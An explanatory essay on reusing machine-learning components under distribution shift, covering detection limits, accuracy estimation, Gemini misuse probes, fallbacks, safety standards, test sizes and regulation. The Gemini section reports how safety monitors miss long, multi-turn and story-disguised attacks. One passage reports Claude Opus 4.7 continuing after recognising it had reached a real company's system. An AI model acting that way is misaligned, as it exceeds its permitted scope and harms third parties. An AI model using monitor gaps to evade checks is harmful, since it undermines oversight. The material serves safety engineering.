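These networks are old and small, but a recent result for a fine-tuned language model is no better. When Shen and colleagues tested their detectors of machine-written text on kinds of text missing from the training data, the detectors gave 99.4% of 10,000 samples a probability of being machine-written of at most 5% or at least 95%. Only 69% of those near-certain answers were correct. Abstaining on the uncertain samples would have removed about 60 texts and left roughly 3,000 errors.

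### What familiar examples can teach a detector

A better detector might solve the problem, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when a training method can produce one in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Engineers train such a detector only on familiar inputs, because they don't know which unfamiliar ones will turn up. Detection counts as learnable if some training method approaches the best result its class of detectors can achieve as it gets more familiar examples. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the engineers consider possible.

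Without assumptions that rule out some kinds of unfamiliar input, detection cannot be learned with any class of detectors worth considering, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. For example, the same X-ray might come from a patient with ordinary pneumonia or one with a new disease. The best decision depends on how common the new disease is, and familiar examples contain no information about that.

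Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be unlearnable even when no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. Without this overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee is probably of little practical use.

The paper also shows that detection can be learnable if there are only finitely many possibilities for the familiar data and they satisfy a further condition. Its theory supports detecting images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for detectors judged by AUROC, so a badly chosen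 cut-off does not fully explain the problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that these results make the task look more hopeless than it is. They first strengthen one result, showing that if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable no matter which detector engineers use or how many examples they collect. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance from every familiar one.

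Suppose the inputs are points on a line, every unfamiliar input is more than 2 away from every familiar one, and the training examples are at 3, 4 and 9. A detector can safely accept everything from 1 to 6 and from 7 to 11, because each of those points is within 2 of a training example. It rejects 6.5, perhaps wrongly, until it is given an example within 2 of that point. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it raises fewer false alarms as new examples fill the gaps.

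This gives distance methods a theoretical basis and may explain why they do well on benchmarks, which often pair very different collections of images. It is less reassuring for a hospital using a system trained on lung scans. A scan of a foot may be far from the training data, but a scan of a lung with a new disease, or from a slightly different scanner, may not be.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

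An alarm shows at most that the inputs look different, but the hospital wants to know how many answers are now wrong. Several methods can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, but each requires an assumption about how the data has shifted.

| Estimate | How to calculate it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Average the model's confidence on target inputs | The model is still calibrated |
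| Confidence threshold | Count target inputs above a threshold set on source data | That share still matches accuracy |
| Importance weighting | Weight source errors by how common each kind of input is in the target setting | P(y given x) is unchanged, and the source data cover the target inputs |
| Class reweighting | Weight the source error for each class by its estimated new frequency | P(x given y) is unchanged |
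| Agreement between models | Read accuracy off the line that the models' agreement rates follow | Accuracy follows nearly the same line |

The assumption behind average confidence can be badly wrong. The text detectors gave nearly every sample a confidence of at least 95%, so this method would have put their accuracy at 94% or more, when it was actually about 69%. In the clinic example, the estimated error rate also depended on which kind of shift the team assumed.

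Labelling a few inputs reduces the need for such assumptions. To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a classifier is most certain come from the target setting, then checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, labelling between one in 1,000 and one in 100 samples was enough to get a good approximation of target accuracy. But inputs chosen this way may be harder than average, so a team that wants the overall error rate should label a random sample instead.

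### When only the correct answers change

Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide whether each claim is covered, and the model is wrong on 5% of claims. The insurer then changes its policy. For simplicity, assume the change reverses the correct answer for a random 25% of claims. Customers keep sending the same kinds of claims as before, so this is a pure concept shift.

On the unaffected 75%, the model is still wrong 5% of the time. On the other 25%, its old correct answers are now wrong and its old mistakes are now right, so it is wrong 95% of the time:

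new error = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275

The error rate has risen from 5% to 27.5%, but no input monitor can detect the rise, because the input claims have not changed. The model's confidence, the distances to training examples, the disagreement among retrained copies and the results of batch tests therefore stay the same.

Labelling fifty claims under the new policy would reveal the problem. The insurer should expect two or three errors among them if nothing has changed, and about 14 after the change. If it investigates whenever it finds eight or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 0.3% of checks and miss this change in about 2%.

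The reviewers must apply the new policy, because fifty old claims with their old labels would not reveal the change. Detecting a small change also takes far more labels. If the policy reversed only 2% of the answers, the error rate would rise to 6.8%, and the insurer would need about a thousand labelled claims for a good chance of noticing. In a hospital, the correct answer may arrive weeks after the X-ray, and the detector keeps making mistakes in the meantime.

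### The monitors on Gemini

Many monitors are themselves learned components, so they can fail for the same reasons as the models they monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind encountered this problem when it built monitors to detect users asking its language model Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks.

A second language model can read every prompt, but this is expensive. A probe is a much smaller model that uses the numbers Gemini has already computed while processing the prompt. For each token j, these form a list xⱼ, and the simplest probe multiplies the list by learned weights w and averages the results over all n tokens:

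score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss an attack in a long prompt. Suppose each token of a 1,000-token attack scores +5 and each token of harmless code scores −1. The attack alone averages +5. In a 900,000-token prompt where the rest is harmless code, the average is about −0.99, so the probe treats the prompt as harmless.

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of attack. Some attacks unfolded over several turns of conversation, and in others a language model had rewritten the request as part of a story. These are the shares of attacks that the monitor missed and of harmless long prompts that it flagged.

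| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
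| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The simple probe's result on short attacks didn't indicate that it would miss nearly every long one. Training on long prompts solved that problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changing how the probe combines its scores gave a similar result with short training prompts. The researchers' preferred version calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest, so harmless code elsewhere can't lower an attack's score.

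Using the highest score can cause false alarms on long prompts, because a longer prompt has more harmless passages that might score high by accident. One probe that used the highest single-token scores caught all of the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

Combining the probe with a language model also helped. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model reads only those with scores between two thresholds. When the probe passed 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Such a combination could beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But it depends on the probe giving intermediate scores to the cases it would get wrong, so it would have done little for the text detectors, which gave nearly every case a confident score.

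Changing the probe's design did not solve the problems caused by the other shifts. The preferred probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and more than two-fifths of the story attacks, and no monitor did best on every kind of input. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Such attackers look for inputs the monitor misses, so a low error rate on a fixed set of attacks may not last.

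Google has put probes based on this work into use. A monitor that catches most straightforward attacks with little computation is worth having, but most of its alarms can be false when attacks are rare. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a million short prompts would contain 100 attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them and also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Blocking every flagged user would mostly punish innocent people, but sending the flagged prompts to a second check would be reasonable.

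### What to do when the alarm sounds

The simplest response is for the component to abstain, or give no answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a wrong answer costs 100 and a human review costs 5, the component should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. This calculation needs a probability that remains reliable under the shift, and the experiments on confidence showed that this is hard to get. Abstaining also leaves the work for people to do. If a new scanner makes the detector abstain on 60% of X-rays, radiologists suddenly get back 60% of their old workload, perhaps after the hospital has cut radiologist jobs.

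A moving machine needs something else to take control. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) discuss an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers using that estimate. They propose a statistical model of the network's error that gives each estimate a range of uncertainty. Among other uses, they suggest it for switching to a different configuration while the aircraft is running.

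Suppose the wheel must stay within 2 metres of the line, and the network estimates that the wheel is 0.5 metres to the right of it. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the chance that the wheel is already outside the limit is about 0.1%. If rain on the lens raises the standard deviation to 1 metre, the chance is about 7%, and the aircraft should slow down, stop or use another sensor. This check works only if the uncertainty estimate is still accurate in the rain.

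The fallback should be simple enough to check thoroughly, and it must not depend on whatever has failed. A second network that uses the same wet camera is a poor fallback. The system also has to switch in time. A hospital can use a test that needs 1,000 images to detect on Friday that its X-rays changed during the week, but an aircraft on a taxiway has to detect a problem from the current image.

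Handing over to a person takes time. A radiologist can usually read a flagged X-ray an hour later without harm to the patient, but a driver who has been reading a book may need several seconds to understand what is happening on the road, and the car must operate safely until then. The person must also be able to do the job without the component, which becomes less likely if the component has done it for years.

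When a component detects that it has left its operating conditions, the response should not depend on its own judgement. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system and continued anyway. Software outside the model would have stopped it by cutting the connection as soon as the model recognised this.

Sometimes no safe fallback exists. Ariane 5's guidance unit detected its own error and shut down, which would have been harmless on the launch pad but destroyed the rocket in flight. Similarly, an aircraft can safely stop on a taxiway but not just after take-off. An alarm adds little protection in such conditions, so engineers have to show beforehand that the component will work, or keep it out of situations it cannot safely leave.

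## What should be shown before a component is reused?

Engineers have to describe the conditions a component will be used in before they can show that it will work there. The car industry calls this description the operational design domain (ODD). It lists the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic that engineers designed a system for, and their evidence that the system is safe applies only to those conditions.

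*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) defines the operational design domain (ODD) of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar finds objects on a collision course, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether each one is a pedestrian. The ODD is a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car travels at 70 km/h or less, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or walks or runs in a straight line. The team did not design SMIRK to recognise people sitting or lying on the road.

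The researchers chose such easy conditions so that they could finish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Even so, the safety case for this one component needed 34 documents, datasets and other items. The ODD determined what they had to test. They simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, varying the speed, direction and distance, and kept some of the pedestrian figures back for the final test. Comparing the ODD with the data exposed gaps. The simulator's catalogue had no girls and no female road workers, so the results don't cover them, although both may walk along a country road.

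### Elements built out of context

A supplier that sells one component to many carmakers can't describe every vehicle in advance. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows the supplier to develop a "safety element out of context". Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the supplier bases the component on assumptions about what the vehicle will require and what will surround the component. The company that builds the component into a vehicle must then show that these assumptions hold for that vehicle.

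The standard also lets companies qualify existing software that wasn't written for reuse, or use its service record as evidence. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024) covers existing software in more detail. A service record is persuasive only if the new conditions resemble the old ones, which Ariane 5's engineers did not check.

Šljivo and colleagues criticise the standard for not explaining how to record and check assumptions systematically. They propose contracts of the form ⟨A, G⟩, in which the component guarantees G if assumption A about its surroundings is true. Strong contracts must hold wherever anyone uses the component, while weak ones add guarantees for particular settings. They applied the idea to software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines. For example, a strong contract might assume an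 arm of 2 to 6 metres and guarantee that the arm never hits its end stops. A weak contract might also guarantee positioning to within 2 centimetres for arms shorter than 4 metres. A machine with a 5-metre arm gets only the first guarantee, so its engineers know they must measure positioning accuracy themselves.

A contract for Ariane 5's guidance unit could have stated the assumption that horizontal bias would fit in a 16-bit integer, and someone would then have had to check the new trajectory. A contract for a learned component is harder to write because the guarantee is a rate, such as "misses at most 1 person in 1,000", and the assumption is that inputs and correct answers occur together as often as they did in the source setting. No data sheet can confirm that assumption for a new site, so part of the check has to be a test.

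### What the newer standards add

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard did not address the specific features of machine learning, which can create hazards even when no part has malfunctioned. For example, a network can miss a pedestrian in a dark coat while working as its parameters dictate. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Simkin (2021) gives that standard's two sources of hazard as insufficient specification and insufficient performance. The specification is insufficient if it does not require a braking system to react to people lying in the road, and the performance is insufficient if the network misses them despite that requirement.

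Borg and colleagues describe the ISO 21448 process as a loop. Engineers test the scenarios they know to be hazardous, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known hazards. They modify the system until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Moving the system to a new setting creates new unknown scenarios, so engineers have to start the search again.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too changeable, for detailed requirements that would fit every case, so the document guides engineers in building a safety argument for their own project. An argument made for one vehicle therefore can't replace an argument about the next. The document also covers field data, periodic reassessment, and the retraining and re-approval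 of models in use. ISO already lists it for revision.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for performance. It calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case remains true during use. If the claim is that a detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000, a higher miss rate in checked recordings refutes it, even if nobody has been hurt.

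*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, explains how to assemble a safety case for a learned component in six stages, from defining the scope to deployment. Engineers must record the assumptions the component depends on and monitor them during use. For example, a car whose pedestrian detector depends on daylight can measure the light level and return control to the driver when it falls too low. Engineers must also repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component.

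The light meter works because somebody listed the assumption and a sensor can check it. A team can't list or monitor a shortcut that nobody has noticed. The standards and AMLAS make a team's reasoning easier to inspect, but they can't guarantee that its list of assumptions is complete.

### From a warehouse to a yard

Suppose a firm has a detector that stops its warehouse forklifts when a person is in the way, and wants to fit it to loaders in an outdoor yard. The firm decides that the detector may miss at most 1 person in 1,000. With 50 encounters a day, a detector that just meets this limit would miss about one person every 20 days, so the yard also needs barriers, speed limits or another sensor.

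The firm first lists what the detector's developers assumed. It draws on the supplier's documents, the records of the training data and the experience of the people who installed the detector. The firm then compares each assumption with conditions in the yard.

| Condition | Warehouse | Yard | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Constant lamps | Low sun, dusk, headlights | Test each kind of light |
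| Weather | None | Rain, fog, snow | Test it, or stop work in it |
| People | Staff in yellow vests, standing | Visitors without vests, drivers crouching by wheels | Record new examples |
| Speed and distance | 8 km/h, up to 10 metres | 20 km/h, up to 30 metres | Test at the longer range |
| Camera | Clean, 2 metres up | Dusty, 3.5 metres up | Test the new position with dirt on the lens |
| Person who can intervene | Driver on the forklift | Nobody | Reconsider how much harm a miss can do |

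The last row can change the requirement even if the detector works equally well in both places. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could usually compensate for a pedestrian their system missed by braking, but had almost no chance of counteracting sudden, needless braking. On a loader without a driver, nobody can compensate for a missed person. Asaadi and colleagues note that safety has meaning mainly for a whole system, so the firm can't set the detector's requirements by studying the detector alone.

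The firm can also reduce the number of conditions it has to test by changing the yard. It can require vests, keep visitors behind a fence and stop the loaders at dusk. Lohn mentions a similar restriction for driverless cars, running them in sunny, dry places instead of snowy ones. Such restrictions offer protection only if someone enforces them.

### How many encounters are enough?

For the local test, the firm records people crossing the loaders' paths and counts how many the detector fails to notice in time to stop. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters is

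(1 − p)ⁿ

The firm wants this probability to be at most 5% when p is 0.001, so that a detector at the limit or worse would rarely pass:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 encounters without a miss are therefore enough for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the firm is prepared to accept one miss, it has to include the probability of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

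The answer is now about 4,740 encounters. Accepting two misses would take about 6,300.

A good detector is more likely to pass the longer tests. One that misses only 1 person in 10,000 has a 74% chance of no misses in 3,000 encounters, but a 92% chance of at most one miss in 4,740. The firm has to choose which test to run before it starts. If it plans for 3,000 encounters, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,740, a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

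Now suppose the firm has 3,000 frames from 30 videos, each showing one person for 100 frames, and the detector misses nobody. The formula does not apply, because frames from the same video are not independent. They show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a detector that recognises the person in one frame will probably do so in the next. The effective number of independent observations is roughly

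n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per video and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same video. If ρ is 1, n_eff is 30, and the data show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below 9.5%, which is 95 times the limit. Even if ρ is 0.1, n_eff is about 275 and the bound is about 1.1%.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest making up for a detector that is only 80% accurate by taking the majority result from a series of frames. Correlated frames also weaken this safeguard. Taking the majority doesn't help if a dark coat hides the person in every frame, just as voting among components doesn't help when they share their errors.

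Even independent encounters can fail to represent the conditions the detector will face. If only 60 of the 3,000 took place in rain, they show only that the miss rate in rain is below about 5%. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of five kinds of weather, the firm would need about 15,000 encounters. It also needs many different people, since 20 workers who each walk past 150 times provide little evidence about whether the detector will notice a new visitor. If the firm fine-tunes the detector after a failed test, it needs new recordings for the next test.

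### Silent running, release and withdrawal

After the local test, the firm runs the detector while drivers operate the loaders as before. The software records when it would have stopped the loaders but doesn't stop them. Hawkins and colleagues call this a shadow deployment. It exposes problems that tests on prepared recordings can miss, such as a slow computer or a lens that gets dirty by noon.

Reviewers who look only at the moments when the detector reported a person will find every false alarm but none of the people it missed. To find those, they need to watch footage chosen at random or compare the detector's log with another record, such as signals from tags that workers carry.

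A silent run also can't show how people will behave once the detector is in control. Workers may walk closer to a loader they expect to stop. The firm should therefore release the detector in stages, perhaps starting with one slow loader, in daylight, with a driver on board. Lohn points out that driverless cars entered service this way, in small numbers and in confined places, but that the approach suits nuclear power plants less well because a single failure there could be catastrophic.

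The firm then keeps checking a sample of encounters against the correct answers, because a monitor that uses only inputs can't detect every harmful change. Suppose the firm reviews 1,000 encounters a month and withdraws the detector if it finds two misses in that month. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would trigger this rule by chance in about 0.5% of months. If the rate rose to 5 in 1,000, the chance of triggering the rule within a month would be 96%. If it rose only to 2 in 1,000, the chance would be 59%, so a smaller deterioration may take several months to find.

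The firm should write this rule before the release and name the person who can enforce it, because once the loaders depend on the detector, managers will find reasons to dismiss two misses. The rule should also cover what replaces the detector and which changes, such as a different camera or a software update, require new tests even without a miss.

### One external test or repeated local tests?

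Medical researchers disagree about how much of this work each hospital has to do. The traditional check, external validation, tests a finished model on patients from outside the population used to develop it. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is insufficient and perhaps unnecessary. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and the result applies to one population in one place and period. Many models also depend on how a hospital delivers care, which differs between sites, so the paper questions how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

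One proposal is recurring local validation. Each hospital tests the model on its own past records, runs it silently (without using its predictions in care), fine-tunes it on the data from that period, and repeats the checks for as long as it uses the model. The Epic Sepsis Model's uneven results across hospitals support this proposal. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model on data from the silent period needs other data to test the fine-tuned model.

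*From bedside to bench* argues that external validation is essential for any tool that will be used outside its development setting, because it shows how stable the relation between predictors and outcomes is. The article also accepts that no tool is ever "fully validated" and that researchers have to repeat the tests as patients and practices change. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) takes a middle position, recommending external validation on new data that represent the target population. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests choosing tests according to who will use the model. A hospital that builds a model for itself can rely on local tests and a silent run, but tests at several institutions become more important if others will use it.

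Both sides agree that one good external result is not enough to show that a model is fit for reuse. They disagree about whether such a result is worth having at all. The defenders of external testing have the better case, mainly because of cost. A test at several hospitals can rule out a bad model before hundreds of hospitals each spend money discovering the same fault.

Small hospitals would find recurring local validation especially hard. If a model's sensitivity is 80%, a hospital with 100 cases of the disease a year can measure it to within about 8 percentage points. A hospital with 10 cases a year has a margin of about 25 points and would need ten years to match the larger hospital's precision, by which time the model and the patients will have changed. Checking the same number of records also takes as much labour at a small hospital as at a large one. If a doctor needs ten minutes to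 establish the correct answer for each record, 1,000 records take about 167 hours.

Youssef and colleagues reply that even a little local data is valuable, and cite a model of patient deterioration that other researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first weeks of the pandemic. A few cases may be enough to improve a model, but not to measure a modest loss of accuracy. Small hospitals could pool their cases, but only if they are alike in the ways that affect the model's performance, and Youssef and colleagues note that nobody has a validated measure of such similarity. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to pay for tests at varied sites, and for each small hospital to run a silent check that would at least reveal a gross failure. A hospital that can't afford even that should limit the model to uses where a mistake does little harm.

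### What the law requires

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the protocol can then make those changes without a new application.

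For example, a plan might let the maker of a pneumonia detector retrain it for a new scanner if its sensitivity on a fixed set of images stays above 90%. Plans can also cover changes that differ between hospitals, so they are compatible with local fine-tuning. But they are voluntary and concern the manufacturer's changes, so a plan doesn't oblige a hospital to retest the device when its patients or scanners change.

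The EU's AI Act assigns most duties for high-risk systems to the provider, usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a firm buys a general program for summarising documents and adapts it to rank job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The firm becomes the provider and must manage the risks, write the technical documentation and have the system assessed for conformity with the Act. The original supplier must give the firm the necessary information and help, unless it had clearly ruled out making the system high-risk.

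These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 25 covers changes of name, design and purpose, but a component can fail without any of these changes. A hospital that installs an unaltered detector for its stated purpose does not become the provider, even if its patients are unusual. As the user of a high-risk system, it will have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls are sufficiently representative. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use specified by the provider. An exact description of them makes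 it easier for a buyer or a court to see when someone has gone beyond them.

### Model cards as a record of assumptions

Developers often describe those conditions in a model card, a short document that accompanies a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card should state the intended uses, the training and test data, the results for different groups and conditions, and known limitations. With a complete card, a buyer could fill in most of the first column of a table like the one for the yard.

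Few cards are that complete. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Buyers most need the last two to judge whether a model will work in a new setting. Commercial medicine seems to have a similar problem. Lu, Callahan and colleagues, cited by Youssef and colleagues, reported in 2021 that the documentation for commonly used clinical prediction models adhered poorly to existing reporting guidelines.

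A completed section of a card can still be too vague to use. The yard's engineers can't check a warning that a component "may perform less well in poor light". If the card instead gives the test conditions, such as "tested on 4,000 encounters between 200 and 1,000 lux, with no tests below 200", they know that the tests didn't cover dusk, and they can measure the yard's light with a meter. A card should also record how the developers decided which answers were correct, because two hospitals can use the same word for different diagnoses.

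A precise card can help a buyer find a shortcut that its writers did not discover. An engineer who reads that everyone in the training videos wore a yellow vest might suspect that the detector relies on vests, and could test this by asking a few colleagues to take theirs off.
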